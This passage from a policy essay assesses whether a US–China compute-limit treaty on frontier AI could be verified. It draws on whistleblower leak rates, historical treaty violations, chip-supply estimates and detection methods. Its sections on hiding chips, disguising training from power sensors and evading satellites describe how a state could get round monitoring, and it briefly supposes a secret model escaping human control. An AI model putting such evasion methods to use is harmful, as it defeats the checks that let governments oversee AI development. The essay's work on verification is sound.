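| 0.0004% (lowest Grimes estimate) | 0.4% | 2% |

The American evidence falls well short of supporting the assumption that Americans would quickly expose a violation. Grimes deliberately set the estimated leak rates low, for instance by counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as insiders to PRISM, when far fewer probably knew about it. But all three secrets came out, and including secrets that never did would lower the rates. The hawks seem right that a commercial laboratory in California would struggle to hide a violation for long, but they may overrate how quickly Americans would expose one inside a classified program, where everybody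 has a security clearance and disclosure is a crime.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides another check. It covers 30 well-known whistleblowers, 73 percent of them in American cases. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. The average secret presumably lasts longer, because the sample contains only people who succeeded in raising the alarm. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers, and four received death threats. Still, at least 87 percent seem to have had moral reasons for speaking, and an engineer who thinks a secret model might escape human control has a strong moral reason to speak.

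The number of insiders matters as much as their nationality. A Chinese program with 10,000 insiders, each with a 0.01 percent chance of talking, would be exposed as quickly as an American one with 1,000 insiders at 0.1 percent. But a careful government would limit the number of insiders by not telling data center technicians what the center is training. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret program will also need fewer people who might have doubts about it.

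### How secrets get out of a closed country

An insider can expose a treaty violation without a free press by reaching a single foreign government. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled Iraq, where speaking out was at least as dangerous as it is in China today. His defection exposed the extent of a nuclear weapons program that Iraq had been hiding from international inspectors. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, note that Iraq then came into apparent compliance with most of its nuclear obligations.

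Secrets leak from China too. Beijing began mass detentions in Xinjiang in 2017 and at first denied that the camps existed. Researchers found them in satellite images and in construction tenders that local governments had posted online, and in 2019 somebody passed internal Party documents to foreign journalists. But an AI training run could be easier to hide than the camps, because it doesn't involve enormous numbers of prisoners whose relatives might speak out. China is also good at catching spies. Between 2010 and 2012 it broke up the CIA's network of informants, killing or imprisoning more than a dozen people, according to later American news reports.

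Safety advocates also point out that Chinese laboratories publish papers and give away models, so outsiders can see roughly how good they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI inspectorate could monitor public research as the atomic energy agency monitors scientific journals, but says this would probably work mainly against violators who are not trying to hide. A secret project would stop publishing, though the silence itself can reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

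Several proposals would make it easier for insiders to report violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that governments could set these up within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would void nondisclosure terms that stop people from reporting violations, and would make mistreating a whistleblower itself a violation.

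A government determined to cheat could intercept or alter a whistleblower's messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes that all the relevant employees visit the inspectors in person, for the same length of time, so that their government cannot tell who reported something. This would probably help persuade an engineer who is single and willing to emigrate to speak up, but it would do much less for one whose parents live in Shanghai, where the government could punish them.

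*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes a less demanding measure: leaders would publicly announce that secret frontier AI work is a serious offense "even if directed by a superior." In the United States, this would strengthen protections that already partly exist. If Xi made the announcement, a Chinese engineer might wonder whether he meant it, but an official who later ordered such work would have to explain why the order contradicted Xi's public statement.

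Beijing would have reasonable grounds to dislike most of this. Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines and offering American visas to foreigners who report violations. Chinese security officials would call it espionage to pay Chinese engineers for secrets and then resettle them in America, with some justification. They would find it easier to accept a program run by an international body that made the same offer to Americans.

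### Three treaties that went wrong

Hawks often support the asymmetry argument with history. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which favors talks but opposes signing anything, says that Japan openly abandoned naval limits in 1934 while its former partners were still planning around them, and that the Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 biological weapons treaty and cheated. Dodge and Hochberg cite the 1919 Versailles Treaty. The three treaties failed in different ways, and only the Soviet case closely resembles what hawks fear from China.

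The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. It provided no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide, and the parties could count each other's reasonably well. They were worse at judging the size of ships. Japan built some cruisers heavier than the 10,000-ton limit, and other navies did not fully realize it.

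Japan left the treaty openly. It gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. It then began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and concealed its size well enough that Western navies badly underestimated it. The R Street Institute is right that the others lost time. The United States, Britain and France had agreed in 1936 to keep a 35,000-ton limit on their new battleships, with a clause that let them raise it if an outsider built bigger ones. They used that clause in 1938.

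The treaty also probably did not favor Japan overall. The United States had far more industry and could have outbuilt Japan at any time in the 1920s. It chose not to build all the ships the treaty allowed, and Congress did not authorize a navy of full treaty strength until 1934. Many Japanese admirals hated the treaty because it kept their navy inferior. The lesson for AI agreements is mostly about how a party withdraws and what the others have ready when it does.

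The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, so the Soviet violation was not a failure of inspection. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons program behind a network of apparently civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Washington voiced its suspicions in 1980, and Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The R Street Institute's claim that the other parties never saw the violation coming is therefore too strong, but they had no right to inspect Soviet sites. The truth came out after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

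Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people. One decisive defector in about 15 years is a rate of around 0.0002 percent per person per year, half the lowest American rate Grimes found. The comparison is crude, because most of the 30,000 knew only part of the secret and American and British intelligence had other clues. But it suggests that secrecy rules may matter more than the type of government, since a Soviet germ laboratory and an American intelligence agency both kept their secrets far better than an ordinary company would.

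The United States also gave up less under the convention than the hawks imply. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. A compute cap would be different, because American companies very much want to keep building. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the convention has no inspectors partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

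The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Koch and colleagues describe how the Allies then weakened the inspections by asking Germany to set up a committee to coordinate them. The German army filled the committee with opponents of the treaty, who delayed inspectors and warned sites of upcoming visits.

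Even so, the inspectors reported many violations in December 1924, including a reconstructed general staff, converted arms factories and excess equipment. Britain and France pulled their troops out of the northern Rhineland anyway and disbanded the inspectors in early 1927, with most of the violations unresolved. Other German activities escaped the inspectors or lay outside the treaty's terms. The arms maker Krupp designed tanks that it called tractors, and nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union.

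Verification under the Treaty of Versailles was patchy, but enforcement was the bigger failure. In the early 1920s, when Britain and France jointly threatened to occupy more territory, Germany met most of their demands. Later the two governments disagreed and grew tired of enforcing the treaty. Koch and colleagues think unequal stakes may be the most important cause of violations. Germany cared more about rearming than the Allies cared about stopping it.

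Dodge and Hochberg use the Treaty of Versailles to show that treaties bind law-governed countries and not their rivals. It is an awkward example, because the German government that evaded the treaty in the 1920s was a democracy. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the violations at length in the country's free parliament in December 1926, but neither Berlin nor the Allies acted. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation. Courts and newspapers enforce a treaty only if people regard it as legitimate, and most Germans thought the victors had imposed this one by force. Americans might also come to see an AI agreement as illegitimate if they thought China was cheating.

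A fourth case from Koch and colleagues is more hopeful. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, while two American administrations insisted on demolition. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to tear the radar down. An autocracy reversed its violation without a war, although Gorbachev's reforms probably helped as much as American persistence.

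### Do autocracies break more treaties?

Individual cases can support almost any view, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many. The best evidence for the hawks comes from the laws of war. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that democracies were more likely to obey a treaty if they had ratified it, while for other governments ratification made no difference. This is close to what Dodge and Hochberg claim.

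Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, uses data on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Researchers judged how each side treated each enemy on nine subjects, such as prisoners, civilians and poison gas. Compliance was full in 41 percent of 947 cases, high in 32 percent, low in 21 percent and almost absent in 6 percent. When both sides had ratified a treaty, each was more likely to answer the other's conduct in kind, whether good or bad.

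Compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians, where any soldier can commit a crime, and best on chemical and biological weapons, which governments usually control from the top. Frontier AI is more like those weapons, since few organizations can afford to develop it. Central control makes it easier for a government to comply if it wants to, but also easier to organize a deliberate violation.

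These findings have limits. Information on many of the wars is thin, and the researchers assumed that a country had not used chemical or biological weapons if specialist histories did not mention any use. An undiscovered program or an unused stockpile would therefore count as compliance. Most of the violations also happened in front of an enemy who could usually detect them and retaliate, whereas a secret training run has no such observer.

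*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) compares different kinds of autocracy with democracies. Only party dictatorships dominated by one person did clearly worse, signing more agreements and keeping fewer of them. The other kinds differed little from democracies. China fit the one-person category poorly when the Party replaced its top leader every ten years, but it has become a better fit since Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and took a third term. Chyzh also found that every kind of government complied less when its partner was one of these dictatorships, so the United States might not fully comply with a deal with Xi either.

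There is evidence that some dictators sign treaties with no intention of complying. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* argues that brutal governments join that treaty and then openly violate it to show opponents how far they will go to stay in power. This logic hardly applies to AI, because foreign powers have little reason to retaliate when a government tortures its own citizens, which does not put them at a military disadvantage as breaking an AI agreement could.

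Military alliances are another kind of promise, and research is divided on whether democracies keep them more reliably. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, argue that democracies are such credible allies that their partners can safely spend less on weapons. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, reply that reliability depends on geography, threats and the opportunity to back out. They argue that democracies look dependable because they tend to be in peaceful places where nobody calls on them to fight. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* suggests that democracies may form more lasting alliances because they gain more credibility from a formal commitment than other governments do.

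Newer work has not settled the question. Kovac, Dothan and Spruk (2026), in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, describe autocracies as spreading noncompliance to their neighbors, but their data are UN General Assembly votes, not treaty violations. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, say that nobody has studied the question systematically. They designed a survey of 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, and expected officials in democracies and autocracies to think more alike about technical agreements than about political reforms. If they are right, that is mildly encouraging for a compute cap, although in China leaders well above the civil service would decide whether to break one.

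The research partly supports the hawks. Autocracy probably raises the risk of cheating, particularly when one leader dominates, but none of these studies covers an agreement much like an AI limit. Americans may also overestimate how much more likely China is to cheat than the United States. Schmid, writing for Democracy Without Borders, reports that citizens of democracies judge the same behavior more harshly when an autocracy is responsible. An ambiguous chip count in Guizhou would therefore cause more outrage in Washington than an identical one in Texas.

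### Beijing's version of the worry

Chinese officials can make their own asymmetry argument without assuming that the United States would cheat, because it has often rejected or left agreements. The Senate rejected the Versailles Treaty after President Woodrow Wilson had helped to write it. In 2002 the United States quit the ABM Treaty, although it had earlier spent six years getting Moscow to comply with it over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

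Some of these exits had good reasons. Washington left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after complaining for years, with its allies' support, that Russia was violating it. Most of the exits were also lawful. Lawful withdrawal has an advantage over secret cheating, because a partner who gets notice can prepare. But Japan's 1934 notice of withdrawal was lawful too, and the R Street Institute presents it as a warning. If an American president cancelled a predecessor's AI agreement, Beijing would see the United States as acting much as Japan did.

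The American government can also keep secrets. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were working on an atomic bomb. The public learned about it when the United States bombed Hiroshima, though Soviet spies had known for years. In 1975 Congress learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, after Nixon ordered it destroyed. The toxin had stayed secret for five years despite the country's free press.

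Beijing would have particular trouble verifying limits on classified American AI work. It can read what OpenAI and Anthropic publish and expect American reporters to investigate them, but these sources are little help with a model that an intelligence agency trains for itself. Exempting national security work from a cap would leave out the programs that each government most fears in the other, but including it would require American agencies to admit inspectors acting for China, which Congress might oppose even more than the cap itself.

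Because the United States has far more chips, its exit from an agreement would be more dangerous than China's. If both countries dropped a compute cap on the same day, American developers could pull ahead within months. Japan's two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty was useful in the 1930s partly because the battleship *Yamato* took four years to build. A training run can take 90 days, and although a longer notice period would give China more time to prepare, China would still have far fewer chips.

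## Could China hide enough computing power to break a limit?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count missiles. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing email and help design a protein "with no inspectable change in inventory." Inspecting the chips would reveal no more, because a bank and an army can use the same ones. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that verification against a hostile government is almost impossible. McGuire writes that any agreement with China on AI safety would be "impossible to verify", but he does not explain why.

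China hawks are largely right to doubt that rules on how people use AI can be verified. If an agreement banned the use of models to plan cyberattacks, an inspector walking through a data center would see the same racks and cables whether or not anyone was breaking it. Limits on training are easier to check. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for months, so a government that does it secretly has to hide the chips, the building, the electricity and the staff.

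Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China the technology, also depends on tracking hardware. They admit that some chips get past current enforcement, and if Washington can't tell where chips go, export controls will fail too. Tracking chips under a treaty would be harder, though, because many are already in China, where American inspectors would need help from the government they were checking.

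### Why inspectors would start with chips

Chips are easier to track than the other things a frontier AI developer needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and skilled researchers can change projects without outsiders noticing. Chips are harder to hide, partly because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Records from a handful of factories could therefore account for nearly every new AI chip made outside China. Inspectors would need separate access to China's own factories.

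Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus on monitoring chips that governments have declared, with less attention to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They consider hidden chips the weakest point because an inspector can switch off a declared data center but not one that nobody has found.

In the 2025 study *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, three of them from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, describe six layers of checks on compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like electric power. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so a cheater would have to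 defeat all of them. But the study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it warns that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes much the same tools, including, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, inspections of chip factories and a registry of chip locations. Neither study includes a figure for the largest training run an agreement should allow, and the difficulty of verification depends heavily on that figure.

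### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes numerical limits. They are very low because the treaty aims to stop progress toward AI that far exceeds human ability. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second.

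| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any permitted training with more than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or networked | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

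Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect very few individuals, but it would affect almost every AI company and many universities.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find all its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had watched them being destroyed, presumably because breakage is the easiest excuse for a missing chip.

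A developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors to use more than 10²² FLOP, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The developer would show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff, but inspectors could not take away any storage devices.

These terms go well beyond pacing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's researchers count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information.

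Beijing would have its own objection, that a register of every large cluster in China would also serve as a list of targets. The MIRI draft presents this as an advantage because chips gathered in fewer places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. The draft also lets countries request short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites, but a council would have to approve them. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. Unless negotiators exempted challenge inspections from that rule, either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

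### How large is a forbidden training run?

An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.4 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A developer that wanted to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would therefore need:

10²⁷ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 290,000 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 290,000 would draw about 380 megawatts. With a small allowance for the rest of the site, the total is roughly 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times smaller, would need only about 290 chips and less than half a megawatt.

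The last column of this table shows how long a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would take to reach each limit:

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Power | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | 8 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 10 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1 month |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 3 days |

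Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to stop reliably finding data centers smaller than roughly 10,000 chips. If they are right, a cheater with a data center of about that size, which satellites might miss, could break a limit of 10²⁵ operations in a month but would need most of a decade to break a limit of 10²⁷. Low limits are therefore much harder to police than high ones. Of the four proposals in their comparison that name a ceiling, two set it at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's at 10²⁴.

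MIRI's researchers know this, so they want to monitor clusters as small as 17 chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would escape monitoring, would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would work well if inspectors could enforce it, but finding every group of 17 chips in a country the size of China would be extremely hard.

Chips do about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, so the same run will need less power and a smaller building over time. Chinese chips would make a violation bulkier, because Huawei's best current chip has about half the performance of an H100. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need nearly 600,000 of them. If better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, toward the sizes that inspectors find hardest to detect.

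### Finding data centers from outside

Satellites can observe China without its permission, and they already work well for finding large sites. The most useful clue is cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Few buildings that small have a row of cooling towers, so one that does stands out. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, because an operator can cool 1,000 chips with the kind of air-cooled rooftop unit used on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

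Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study using public images, so intelligence agencies can probably do better, but none of the data centers were being deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide chips might be able to conceal 10,000, or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

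Electricity records can also help inspectors find hidden data centers, which draw a steady load day and night, while offices use much less after dark. Worldwide, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency miners and some factories also draw a steady load. In China, state-owned power companies hold the records, so a foreign inspector would see them only if Beijing agreed. A government could also generate power off the grid.

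People looking for data centers can combine these clues with building permits, company reports and sales records. Epoch AI, an American research group that counts the world's AI chips, used this sort of detective work to produce *Diversion and resale* (2026). Finding out which company owns a chip is much easier than finding out which building it is in. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, but its public map of the largest data centers covers only about 15 percent of the total.

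### Checking what the chips are computing

Inspectors who find a cluster need to know whether it is training a forbidden model or running an old one for customers. The crudest solution is to cut the power and make sure it stays off. This is reliable, but neither country would accept it for all its chips, so researchers are working on ways to let legitimate work continue.

One method is to audit how an operator used its chips. The operator declares every job it has run and saves copies of the model at regular points during training. Inspectors pick a few stretches of training at random, rerun them on a computer that both governments trust, and check that they get the same result. They also compare the total computing in the declared jobs with what the chips could have done in that time. If the chips were busy for 90 days and the declared jobs account for only 60, the operator would have to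 explain the other 30. Baker and colleagues describe several unsolved problems with this method, including how to recognize code written to get past this check.

The comparison depends on a trustworthy measurement of how busy the chips were. The operator controls the software that reads each chip's own activity reports and could replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried an outside sensor. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second while the chip trained models, ran finished ones and did unrelated work such as scientific computing. From five seconds of recording, their program could tell the three apart with 97 percent accuracy.

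Gargiulo and Kulp then took the cheater's role and tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. A detector trained on other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the attempts for three of the four. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, which rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule aimed at the trace that training leaves. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, a cheater would need more than three times as many chips to finish on schedule.

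These results are promising, but they come from one chip and fairly small models, and a real cheater would think of more than four methods. Someone would also have to guard the sensor, probably around the clock. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which appeared in November, goes further and uses such measurements to check what an operator has declared, again with an H200.

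Sensors that monitor a whole data center give poorer evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test of three decision rules on power readings. All three misclassified five harmless kinds of work as training in at least 97 percent of cases, and two of them detected one form of real training only about half the time. False alarms would be a serious political problem. Inspectors would learn to ignore them if they were frequent, and a government that wanted to discredit the system could trigger them deliberately.

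Another approach, proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), is to place a tap on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. The tap would turn all passing data into short mathematical fingerprints. An auditor could later pick some fingerprints and demand the original data. The operator could not substitute other data, because the fingerprints would not match. A secret model would be much less useful if nobody could get it out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

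The chips themselves could also be used to check compliance. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed area and produce a signed record of what they ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such features, concludes that they still need research before a treaty could rely on them. The survey cites an assessment that Nvidia's version did not yet cover work spread across several chips, as frontier training always is. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Chinese officials would also suspect that Washington was using Nvidia's chips to spy on them, and American officials would suspect that Beijing had rigged Huawei's chips to produce false records.

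### What each layer would reveal to a rival

| Layer | State of development in late 2026 | What the other government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Companies keep them; the two governments share no registry | How many chips the country makes and buys |
| Registered data centers | Long used for missiles and chemical plants, not for AI | Where to aim in a war |
| Satellites | In use, weak below about 10 MW | Little that it could not already see |
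| Electricity records | Exist, but need the host's cooperation | Power use at industrial and possibly military sites |
| On-site inspection | Routine for civil nuclear plants, untried for AI | Equipment and layout, and perhaps code and data |
| Sensors, network taps and chip security | Prototypes, designs and some commercial features | Possibly details of the models themselves |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | In use, or quick to set up | Mostly what it can steal or someone tells it |

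The most awkward problem is that a sensor sensitive enough to recognize training might also help a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier research in which attackers used a chip's physical emissions to recover the design of a neural network, and even its weights. This worry is somewhat greater for the United States, which has better models to steal. It also gives some support to Dodge and Hochberg's claim that an unscrupulous country learns more from arms control than an honest one does. Engineers can reduce the risk by letting the sensor report only a yes or no, but then both governments have to trust whatever turns the signal into an answer.

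Intelligence agencies avoid this problem because they don't need an invitation. But they often can't show their evidence without exposing a source, and an accusation without public evidence leads to the kind of stalemate that followed the American claims about Lop Nur. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without its owner's help. It also recommends hardware for testing verification tools and a data center built to be fully verifiable.

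Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed US–China agreement, predicts that adequate technology for monitoring declared data centers will be ready within one or two years. MIRI's researchers rely on an older estimate that chip security able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress toward it. Until it is ready, they would keep inspectors in the data centers, which requires no new technology but does require a degree of access that neither government has offered.

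### How much computing power does China have?

Inspectors could judge a Chinese declaration only if they had some idea of the right answer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the four main sources, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
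| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's stock. ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and again got about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck, because both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

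Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined an estimate of how many chips had left legal supply chains, based on indictments and news reports, with an estimate of how many chips Chinese dealers were selling. Publicly alleged cases account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not tested most of these allegations. The total estimate depends mainly on what share of smuggling becomes public, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

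An earlier estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was lower and covered only 2024. It put the total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS researchers found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

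McGuire's figure for Chinese production, about 2 percent of American output, is close to other estimates for 2026. The Hudson Institute, citing the Institute for Progress, puts Huawei alone at 1 to 2 percent of American capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million, and no more than 6 percent even on generous assumptions. Epoch's count includes chips made with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory, its output might stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

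Percentages like these are much less reassuring under a limit than in a race, because a violation takes a fixed number of chips, however many the Americans have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce three times as many chips this year as a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need, so a government that diverted a third of one year's production could, on paper, break even a high limit. American inspectors would need to watch Chinese chip factories, or at least the few Chinese companies that make the memory. If the memory makers had shipped enough for a million chips and Huawei declared only 700,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 300,000.

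Chinese companies can legally rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, and this is probably their largest source of computing power. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment report that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) puts the amount rented at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. The high figure is close to the size of the whole rental market. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because long distances cause delays, but Carnegie's researchers say that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on chips in Southeast Asia.

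Nobody has good figures for rented chips because the US government doesn't require cloud companies to report who their customers are. But the chips are outside China, often in data centers that American companies own or supply. The US could get most of the missing information without China's cooperation, through a reporting rule and some help from Malaysia, Japan and other countries.

A country that expects a limit has a reason to stockpile chips before the agreement. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that a January 2026 US rule would allow sales to China of about 890,000 H200s and similar chips. Chinese companies have ordered few so far, but if they bought the full amount, those chips would roughly match Huawei's output for the year. The sales would at least leave records. MIRI's researchers think that large secret government data centers probably don't exist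 yet in any country, but that this may change as governments come to see AI as a military matter.

### How much could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of public records. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Plan A is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it forecasts that two cooperating governments would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the size of the big data centers.

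If China hid 1.5 percent of the roughly 1.8 million chips inside its borders, it would have about 27,000. These could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months, but a run of 10²⁷ would take them three years. Hiding 1.5 percent of all 20 million chips would yield 300,000, about enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, but those chips would belong to many owners in many countries. The 98.5 percent figure is an average, and a government that had planned its deception for years might hide a much larger share than a careless company would.

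China would find it easier to hide chips than to train with them in secret. It could well keep 290,000 chips off a register, given how many smugglers have already brought in. To use them as a single cluster, it would need a site with the power supply of a small city, which American satellites would very probably detect. It could instead spread the chips over dozens of smaller sites and link them, which developers are getting better at. That would slow the work and add buildings, cables and people that could expose the project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret, though MIRI has an interest in that conclusion because its treaty depends on it.

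A project with only a small secret site would also want more computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that it would try to borrow time on declared clusters, where inspectors reviewing the code might notice unfamiliar methods from elsewhere.

The answer depends on the limit. If it were 10²⁷ FLOP, McGuire's "impossible" would be too strong, because China would have to hide something about as conspicuous as a steelworks. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, he would be close to right for now. One Chinese dealer told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips from him at a time. One such order could train a model at that limit in about 100 days in an inconspicuous building, though whether a violation that small would matter is a separate question. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, satellites become unreliable, and detection would depend mostly on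 spies, informants and how well China's factories kept their records.

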